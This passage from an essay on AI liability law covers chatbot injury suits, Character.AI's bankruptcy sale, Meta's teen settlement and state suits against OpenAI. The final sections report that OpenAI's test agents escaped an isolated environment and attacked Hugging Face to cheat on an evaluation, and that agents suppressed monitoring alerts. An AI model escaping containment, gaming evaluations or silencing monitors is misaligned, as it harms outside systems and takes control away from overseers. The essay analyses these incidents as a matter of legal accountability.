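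### Lawful data and safe models

Copyright damages depend on which works a developer copied and how, so they give developers a reason to change where they get their data. They give developers hardly any reason to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon or might encourage a user to self-harm. A developer that trained on pirated books could owe billions even if it tested its models thoroughly, and doing no safety testing would not make it liable to the *Bartz* plaintiffs if it had bought every book.

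Copyright compliance and safety work overlap most in the controls on what a model produces. Anthropic worried that its models would repeat copyrighted text, so it compared their output with known works to block copies. The threat of a lawsuit can encourage developers to build this kind of filter. But a filter that detects copied passages will not detect dangerous advice written in new words, so developers have to build and test separate safeguards for that.

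The "slog" remark is some evidence that Anthropic, in its first years, would accept legal risk to save time. It is weaker evidence that the company would cut corners on safety, because the people who chose where to get books may not have been the ones who decided whether a model was safe to release, and they may have seen piracy as a financial risk rather than a danger. The company's safety tests and release decisions would be much better evidence, but the copyright claims gave the authors' lawyers little reason to ask for them.

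## Chatbot injury cases and the changes that accompanied them

Unlike copyright claims, lawsuits over injuries to chatbot users are directly about safety. Families allege that a company designed its chatbot badly, tested it too little or failed to warn of its dangers. After families sued Character.AI and OpenAI, both companies changed how they treat children and users in crisis. But regulators and reporters were also pressing them then, so the timing doesn't show that the suits caused the changes.

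### Character.AI from the first suit to the auction

Character.AI lets people design characters and hold long conversations with them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on the company's chatbots. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology that August.

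| Date | Legal or political event | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces tighter content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Families in Texas sue | Announces a separate model for users under 18 |
| May 2025 | The court lets Garcia's product-liability claims proceed | Continues to defend the case |
| August–September 2025 | Texas and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) open inquiries; more families sue | Continues to offer open-ended chat to minors |
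| October–November 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Announces and carries out an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | The company and Google agree to settle with families; Kentucky sues | Keeps the restriction on minors |
| October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy on 12 October | Keeps the service running while it looks for a buyer |
| December 2026 | The auction takes place on 1 December | Excludes under-18s' accounts from the sale |

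Ending open-ended chat for minors was the largest change, because it took the main product away from them instead of filtering what they saw. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company also described measures to monitor conversations more closely and to direct users who mention self-harm to support.

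The January settlements covered Garcia's suit and several others. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, quotes a joint statement from the families' law firm and Character.AI saying the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety. The law firm's praise is weak evidence that the product had become safe, because the two sides issued the statement as they settled.

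Google's involvement makes the settlements harder to interpret. Google had far more money than Character.AI, and more to lose from a ruling that a company can be liable for a chatbot whose technology it licensed. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how the defendants divided the cost. If Google paid most of it, the amount may reflect Character.AI's conduct less than Google's wish to avoid a precedent.

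### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day the company published an account of its safeguards for users in crisis, including a plan for parental controls. It said it had intended to publish more later but did so sooner because of recent cases.

| Date | Legal or political event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; the Raines sue a day later | Describes its plans for parental controls |
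| September 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI's board; the FTC opens its inquiry | Introduces parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits follow in California | Defends the cases |
| January 2026 | California's companion-chatbot law takes effect | Begins estimating users' ages so that it can apply safeguards for teenagers |
| February 2026 | A judge orders the coordination of twelve California cases | Withdraws GPT-4o, the model at issue, from ChatGPT |
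| August 2026 | A judge appoints lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side | Continues to defend the cases |

The parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. They do nothing for a teenager whose account isn't linked. Age estimation is meant to reach those teenagers too, though any such system will get some of their ages wrong.

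The twelve cases are coordinated as a single proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One judge handles the pretrial work, but the claims remain separate, so each family still has to prove what happened to its relative. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs include bereaved relatives and people who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

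MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the February order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, chose four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side and a six-member committee to help them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither order addressed whether OpenAI had been careless.

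*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints in one week of October 2026, along with eight from states. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three of the private suits and expected them to join the San Francisco proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

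OpenAI also faces suits over harm users did to other people. In a federal wrongful-death case, it asked Judge Richard Seeborg to halt the proceedings in favour of the state cases. Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal, partly because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. A company might know that its chatbot could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could encourage violence against someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar dispute over a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues there that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

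### Whether the suits caused the changes

At least four other influences could explain what the companies did:

- **Press coverage.** In August 2025 reporters revealed internal Meta documents that approved chatbots flirting with children, as PPC Land describes. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.
- **Regulators.** Texas began investigating Character.AI that August, and the FTC began asking companion-chatbot companies in September how they tested for safety. Late in 2025 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including both defendants, to demand testing, recall procedures and warnings, according to the State of Connecticut.
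- **New laws.** California's law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for minors.
- **Existing plans.** Both companies were already working on safety features when the first families sued.

Character.AI announced its October 2024 changes on the day Garcia sued, so it must have begun work on them earlier. The threat of a suit may still have influenced them, since a company can learn that one is coming from a lawyer's letter or a reporter's questions.

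Garcia's suit probably contributed to Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors, but other pressures were more recent. The company announced the restriction a year after the suit began and five months after the court let the claims proceed. The FTC had opened its inquiry seven weeks before the announcement, California had enacted its law about two weeks before, and several more families had sued in September. In the announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, though a defendant would have good reason not to credit a pending lawsuit.

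The evidence is stronger that the Raine suit hastened OpenAI's parental controls. The company introduced them within five weeks of the suit, and had said that recent cases led it to publish its plans early. But five weeks is a short time to design and build such a system from nothing, and OpenAI said the work was already under way, so the suit may have brought the launch forward without being the reason for it.

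Regulators also had unusual power over OpenAI that month because it wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. In a letter to the board, they said the plan was subject to their review and raised the recent suicides, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Billions of dollars of investment depended on the restructuring, far more than the company was likely to owe one family. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said later in September that he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he had talked with Sam Altman about the Raine suit and other reports of harm to children.

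Bonta's account suggests that lawsuits and regulation were connected causes of the changes. A complaint can make private conversations public, which can lead reporters to write about them and officials to demand changes. The suit then affects the company through the information it releases, even if the company expects to pay little in damages. Secret settlements reached before anyone files a complaint would prevent this effect.

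The withdrawal of GPT-4o is harder to attribute to the lawsuits. OpenAI had already removed the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, when it launched a successor, and restored it after users complained. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to retire the model before the Raines sued. The later suits may have made it less willing to keep an old model available for users attached to it.

A smaller case shows why exact dates matter. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that a judge then ordered the company to keep it blocked until at least 6 May. The filing can't have caused the suspension, though a warning from her lawyers might have.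 The court order did limit OpenAI, which was no longer free to restore the account.

Dated internal records would be the best evidence of whether the lawsuits caused the larger changes. If engineers already had a budget and a launch date for parental controls in June 2025, the Raine suit did not cause them. If managers rejected the controls in June and approved them in the week after the suit, the suit probably was the cause, especially if managers cited it in their messages.

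A difference-in-differences comparison with companies that faced the same regulatory pressure but no lawsuits from families would also help. It could understate the effect of the suits, because companies may also learn from suits against their rivals.

### How far lawsuits brought Character.AI down

The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the company's troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. His sworn declaration to the court gives more detail. Koebler (2026), in 404 Media's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them. This admission is more credible than the complaint about headwinds because executives often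 prefer to blame outside pressures.

The declaration's figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats from 404 Media, support the admission. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, which would have covered just over half of the 2025 computing bill, leaving nothing for salaries.

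Character.AI then cut its costs, partly by adapting freely available models instead of building its own. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, a total of about $9.5 million a month. If revenue had stayed at its peak and the company had had no legal costs, those two expenses alone would have left it losing $4.2 million a month, or about $50 million a year.

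By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The remaining $4 million to $5 million reflects all other costs, including legal fees, and any fall in revenue from its peak. Direct legal costs were therefore at most about half of the monthly loss, and probably much less, although that figure might not include a large one-off settlement payment.

Lawsuits could have done more damage by frightening investors. Koebler argues that other AI companies also lose money but have survived by raising more cash or by subsidising AI with advertising. Character.AI had a shortfall of $8.5 million a month, so it needed roughly $100 million a year from outside. If investors would have provided that money had there been no lawsuits, the lawsuits brought the company down even though its legal bills were small. Records of failed fundraising talks would show whether that happened. Some employees also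 left because they doubted the company's future, and the lawsuits, the losses or both could have caused those doubts.

### A test of the judgment-proof problem

Character.AI shows that a company's valuation is a poor guide to its ability to pay victims. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. That cash would have paid for less than 11 months of computing at the 2024 rate. Google paid a licence fee of $2.7 billion in 2024, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026), an automated news summary, but press reports at the time said that much of the money went to buy out shareholders. By October 2026 the company put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, so one large jury award could have exceeded everything it owned.

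The theory also predicts that such a company will take too little care, because it ignores harm it could never pay for. Character.AI's record is a weak test of this prediction, though it seems to contradict it. The company placed its strictest limits on minors while it was losing millions of dollars a month. However, regulators can order a company to stop regardless of how much money it has, and the founders and Google faced claims of their own.

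Ending minors' chats may have cost the company little, or even saved it money. Minors held about 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts in the bankruptcy sale. Suppose they used a tenth of the $10 million monthly computing budget but brought in only $400,000 a month through subscriptions and advertising. Ending their chats would then save the company up to $600,000 a month. Revenue and computing costs by age group would show whether this safety measure also saved money.

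The company's earlier decisions would be a better test, since families blame design choices it made before anyone had sued. Founders who expected to sell the company or license its technology within a few years might have worried little about damages that came due later. To know whether the founders thought this way, outsiders would need to see the company's early safety plans and its reasons for rejecting any precautions.

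### What the sale means for claimants

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims must then seek payment from its remaining assets, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. If $30 million were left for $120 million of unsecured claims, a family owed $8 million would receive $2 million. A family whose settlement was still unpaid on 12 October could also receive only part of what it was owed. The pause doesn't ordinarily protect other defendants, so people with unsettled claims may still pursue Google, which can pay in full.

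The auction produced two successful bids. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement, says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC will buy the platform for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The two deals would bring in about $44.7 million in cash if the court approves them after a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

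The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Families with existing claims would be paid from the proceeds and could not pursue the buyer. The contract signed in November went further, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). It required a court order stating that the buyer had no liability for any user's interactions with the chatbots before the sale closed. The contract predates the auction, so the parties may have changed its terms since.

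This protection can help families as well as hurt them, because a buyer will pay more for a business without its old liabilities, which leaves more money for creditors. People who don't yet know they have a claim have the most to lose, because the money may be gone before they come forward. But in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held that General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy sale could not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the car owners had not received proper notice. That ruling does not bind the Delaware bankruptcy court, but claimants there could cite it.

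### Whether safety duties bind the buyer

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the draft contract included none of the states' nine conditions.

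The signed version added promises by Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no contractual promises about privacy or safety after that. The contract also required that the court's order impose no duties on the buyer without its agreement. After the auction, Character.AI described the buyer as committed to high safety standards, but a press statement is much harder to enforce than a contract or court order.

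Forty-two attorneys general objected in late November. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes their argument that nobody may transfer the platform without the safeguards that consumer-protection and chatbot laws require. The company now says the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. That meets one of the states' demands but does not settle how the buyer will check ages or respond to users in crisis.

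General law will apply to the buyer even if the contract doesn't mention safety. Anyone who runs a companion chatbot in California must follow that state's law, and a buyer that injures someone after taking over can be sued for its own conduct. According to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), more state chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the planned closing.

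Those duties may still be hard to enforce through lawsuits for damages. Hong reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it as an initial bidder, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret. If the buyer holds few assets beyond the platform, the next injured user could face another defendant that cannot pay. A court order requiring age checks or insurance would help that user more than a right to sue.

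### What the settlements leave undecided

Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product or, in the rival view that Calvert describes, a service that delivers speech to its users. The question matters because strict liability applies to defective products, whereas a customer harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She ruled before hearing any evidence, and the case settled before an appeals court could review her ruling.

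It is also an open question whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Calvert believes it does, and points out that this protection would defeat most injury claims unless the output met the strict test for inciting violence. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech, so the company could still argue the point again with more evidence.

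Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that people should be free to create works without fearing that a jury will hold them liable because a tiny fraction of the audience behaves harmfully. Matthew Bergman, who represents several families, replies that no child has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, adds that some speech has no constitutional protection. Claims about missing age checks or parental alerts may avoid much of this dispute, because a company could add these features without a court judging the chatbot's words.

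The settlements also leave open what caused the deaths. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to each death. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam's death, cites earlier difficulties in his life and says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. That figure supports OpenAI's claim that its safeguards worked as designed, but a jury could also infer from it that the system repeatedly detected the danger and that the company should have designed it to do more.

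In the Habib suit, the family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to point to other explanations, though the lack of another known cause would not prove that ChatGPT was responsible.

A death after long conversations with a chatbot does not by itself show that the chatbot was to blame, because so many people talk to chatbots in a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people a week. Some of them would have died even if the chatbot had no effect, and it may have helped others to survive.

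The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, alleges that the change to GPT-4o caused his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If OpenAI gave that model to some users earlier than to otherwise similar ones, researchers could use records of many users to compare how often each group later showed signs of crisis. A higher rate among those who received it first would be evidence that the model increased the risk, but each family would still have to prove that it caused the harm in its own case.

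## State suits: the Meta judgment and the cases over OpenAI's agents

State attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they sue it, and they can ask a judge to change how it operates without proving that any particular person was injured. In October and November 2026 they used these powers to bring the first state claims over how a developer tests its models, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. Those cases have only begun, so the best guide to what states can obtain from a large technology company is Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

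### What Meta agreed to pay

States began investigating Meta in 2021 and sued it in 2023. They alleged that it had designed its apps to keep children using them compulsively, misled the public about the harm and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also handled the Breathitt County case, refused in June 2026 to end the states' case before trial. She left the disputes about deception and design for trial, but ruled that Meta had not met the consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied. The trial opened on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing.

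The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and pays them up to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) told investors the total was about $18 billion, payable in yearly instalments over a decade. About $12.7 billion of that is guaranteed, and the other $5.3 billion depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what ten equal yearly payments totalling $12.7 billion are worth today at an interest rate of just under 5 per cent. The guaranteed part therefore probably costs Meta a good deal less than the headline figures.

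New Mexico did not join the settlement. It had won judgments of more than $900 million against Meta in its own case, and Meta is challenging them, according to the technology law scholar Rossini (2026) in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. That is more than $400 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion from the settlement, or about $38 to $54 for each of its 39 million residents. An appeal may shrink New Mexico's award, but the gap suggests that the other states accepted much less money per resident in return for certainty and changes to the apps.

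### Limits on teenagers' use

The settlement is a proposed consent judgment, so it needs the judge's approval. It would change the default settings for under-18s in the participating states, and only a parent could lift the main limits. These limits would become stricter if Meta's rivals accepted similar ones.

| Term | At first | If YouTube and TikTok join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
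| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of these two limits | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's total payments, including Texas | $12.7bn | $18bn |

The stricter daily limit may change less than it seems to. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day, but if each app has its own one-hour limit, as Meta describes, a teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours a day on them. Direct messages are exempt from all the time limits.

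Most of the other terms last ten years. Meta must mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts and offer a non-personalised feed. It must also answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Several terms only require Meta to continue what it already does, such as making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Those terms stop Meta from withdrawing existing protections, but they are not evidence that the suit made the apps safer.

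*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains the clause on rivals. Other platforms can meet the condition by settling on similar terms, by becoming subject to a law that imposes them, or by complying voluntarily and verifiably. The condition can lapse if a new app attracts at least five million teenagers for at least half an hour a day over four months. If a state gives a rival a better deal on comparable claims, the agreement requires that state to offer Meta the same terms.

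Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join, although it would owe another $5.3 billion if they did. Rossini suggests a commercial reason: Meta would otherwise bear the cost of the limits alone while teenagers moved to other apps. If so, it may value equal treatment at more than $5.3 billion. But the appeal cost nothing to publish, and Meta may have expected its rivals to refuse, since each would have to pay a matching $5.3 billion. The states now have an extra reason to pursue those rivals, because a deal with either one could also release money from Meta.

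### Whether the payment is a 1 per cent tax

Rossini calculates that $17 billion is only about 1 per cent of the revenue Meta expects over the decade, which implies total revenue of about $1.7 trillion. As with Anthropic's book settlement, it is more useful to compare the settlement with what the company gained from the conduct, which here concerned teenagers. If under-18s in the participating states accounted for 1 per cent of Meta's revenue, the settlement would equal all the revenue from them, and if they accounted for 5 per cent, it would equal a fifth. Meta's announcement doesn't give their share.

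The word "tax" is also misleading, because a tax normally rises with the activity taxed. Meta will owe the guaranteed $12.7 billion however long teenagers spend on its apps from now on, so the payment itself gives it no reason to reduce their use. The payment can deter Meta and other companies only by making them expect to pay more for similar conduct in future.

### What a court order adds to a payment

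Suppose a platform earns $300 million a year from teenagers' use after midnight and has just paid $1 billion to settle claims over past harm. If it sees a 20 per cent chance each year of another $1 billion bill, its expected cost is $200 million a year, so it still gains by allowing night-time use. A court order to block that use takes the choice away, because a judge can fine the company for contempt and keep raising the fine until it obeys.

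A court order can also produce information. Under the Meta agreement, an independent auditor approved by both sides will have access to the company's staff, systems and internal data and report to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, expects the full reports to stay confidential, leaving parents unable to examine the data themselves.

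The auditor reviews compliance for only five years, although most terms last ten. A family whose child gets around the night-time block cannot sue Meta for breaching the agreement, because only the participating governments can enforce it. But families and school districts keep their own claims, and they can argue that if Meta could add these limits in 2026, it could have added them earlier.

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". He also said that devastating evidence was emerging at the trial and that California was considering new legislation, so by his account Meta had several reasons to settle. Ending the trial kept some of that evidence from the public, and Rossini points out that much of what Meta's internal research showed about young users will now be only partly visible.

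### The first state claims over OpenAI's agents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents (models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes CNBC.

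Within two weeks, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Such a letter is a warning that a suit may follow, not an accusation of breaking the law. Once a company has received one, deleting anything relevant becomes much riskier.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, before the attack. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing safety warnings from staff.

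On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general. The states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The suits are therefore not independent judgements that OpenAI behaved badly.

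The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceived parents and other consumers by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. As in the Meta case, they also object to features that keep people engaged and to the collection of children's data. The states also cite the Hugging Face attack as a further sign that OpenAI's products are less trustworthy than it claimed.

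Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A company has to defend or change its tests to answer such a claim, whereas it can answer a deception claim by promising less.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. That demand concerns activity level, which plaintiffs rarely get to challenge, and would affect models that no consumer has used yet.

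OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections, including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with more safeguards, in August. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

### California's case

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, is mainly about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them without adequate containment or oversight.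 It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had got out. No court has tested these allegations.

The state relies on two legal theories:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experiments closely, but did not do so. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for.
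- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community relies on. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any system connected to the internet. If Hugging Face had sued, its case would have been about its own losses, whereas a nuisance claim can also cover the risk to everyone else.

The deception theory penalises a gap between what a company promises and what it does. A developer that promised to monitor its tests continuously and did so 90 per cent of the time could lose, while one that promised nothing and did no monitoring could win. If the state wins mainly on this theory, other developers may make their published safety policies vaguer. Vagueness would not help them in the same way under the nuisance theory, which depends on the danger itself.

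California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profit from the risky ones. It also wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend almost entirely on what counts as a violation, which California courts decide case by case. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the two would together owe up to $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the complaint attributes to the attacking agents, they would owe up to $88 million. If ten million Californians had each received one misleading assurance, and the court counted each assurance, they would owe up to $50 billion.

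The profits may be even harder to calculate, because OpenAI can say that an internal experiment earned nothing. If it cut corners, it probably gained time. If weaker containment let it release a model a month sooner, the state would need to estimate what that month was worth. Even repaying the full gain would not deter a company that expected to be caught only some of the time.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

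Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is general. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios, Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution, so common practice is not necessarily careful. That was a negligence case, and California has not sued for negligence, but a judge deciding whether OpenAI's tests were unreasonable may find the point persuasive.

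### The order of the pauses and the suits

OpenAI paused some of its work twice between the attack and the suits over its agents. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes more measures and gives the dates of the later pause, which covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

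| Date in 2026 | States and other plaintiffs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Announces the Hugging Face incident |
| By 4 August | 15 attorneys general tell it to preserve records | |
| August | California announces a formal investigation | Announces the two-week pause on 18 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | California serves a subpoena at the end of September | Pauses its most capable models |
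| 14 October | Eight states sue | |
| November | Nonprofits sue on the 12th and California on the 16th | Publishes new containment rules |

Both pauses came before anyone had filed the suits over OpenAI's agents, so the suits cannot have triggered them. The threat of a suit might have, since the letter arrived two weeks before the August announcement and California was already investigating by September. But both pauses also followed failures that would have worried a careful developer even without a legal threat. OpenAI stopped work in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and that is the simplest explanation for that pause.

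The California Attorney General announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) on 30 September, ten days into OpenAI's pause, so the subpoena did not cause the pause. OpenAI resumed work the next day. It may have already planned to resume then, but the subpoena evidently did not persuade it to wait longer.

In November OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Eight states had sued by then, so these changes could be partly a response to litigation. But they also address problems that the incidents had exposed, and they probably took more than a few weeks to design and build, so OpenAI may have begun work on them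 well before October.

Dated internal records would resolve more than the public timeline can, as with OpenAI's parental controls. The states told OpenAI to keep its records of the incident, so some of this evidence should still exist when discovery begins.

### OpenAI's disclosures as evidence

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The eight October complaints cite its statements about Hugging Face. California's complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also gave the state's investigators the figure for losses of control, which appears as "over 80 times" in the complaint and as at least 80 in the attorney general's press release.

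An admission like this is good evidence that the incidents happened, because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate them. It is less useful as a measure of carelessness, because the rate depends on the number of tests. Eighty losses of control would be 0.8 per cent of 10,000 tests but 0.0008 per cent of ten million. The figure also doesn't separate serious attacks from minor ones. California says that it asked for those details and that OpenAI refused.

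Counting admissions can also make the most open developer look the worst. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and reports 80, while another has 200 and reports 10. Judged by their reports, the first company would look eight times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. Evidence rules that protect settlement talks and safety improvements made after an incident would not ordinarily keep such reports out of court.

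Liability may therefore discourage disclosure, as some legal scholars fear. However, OpenAI continued to publish reports about its agents after it received the states' letter, and it had other reasons to do so. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by staying silent.

State investigations also make it riskier for developers to withhold information. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen heavily edited messages, and cites this alleged lack of candour against the company. A family that sues usually has to wait for discovery to see internal documents, but a state can request them before suing and treat a refusal as a further reason to sue. If a court agrees that OpenAI withheld too much, other developers will have less to gain from doing the same.

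### Other developers with similar incidents

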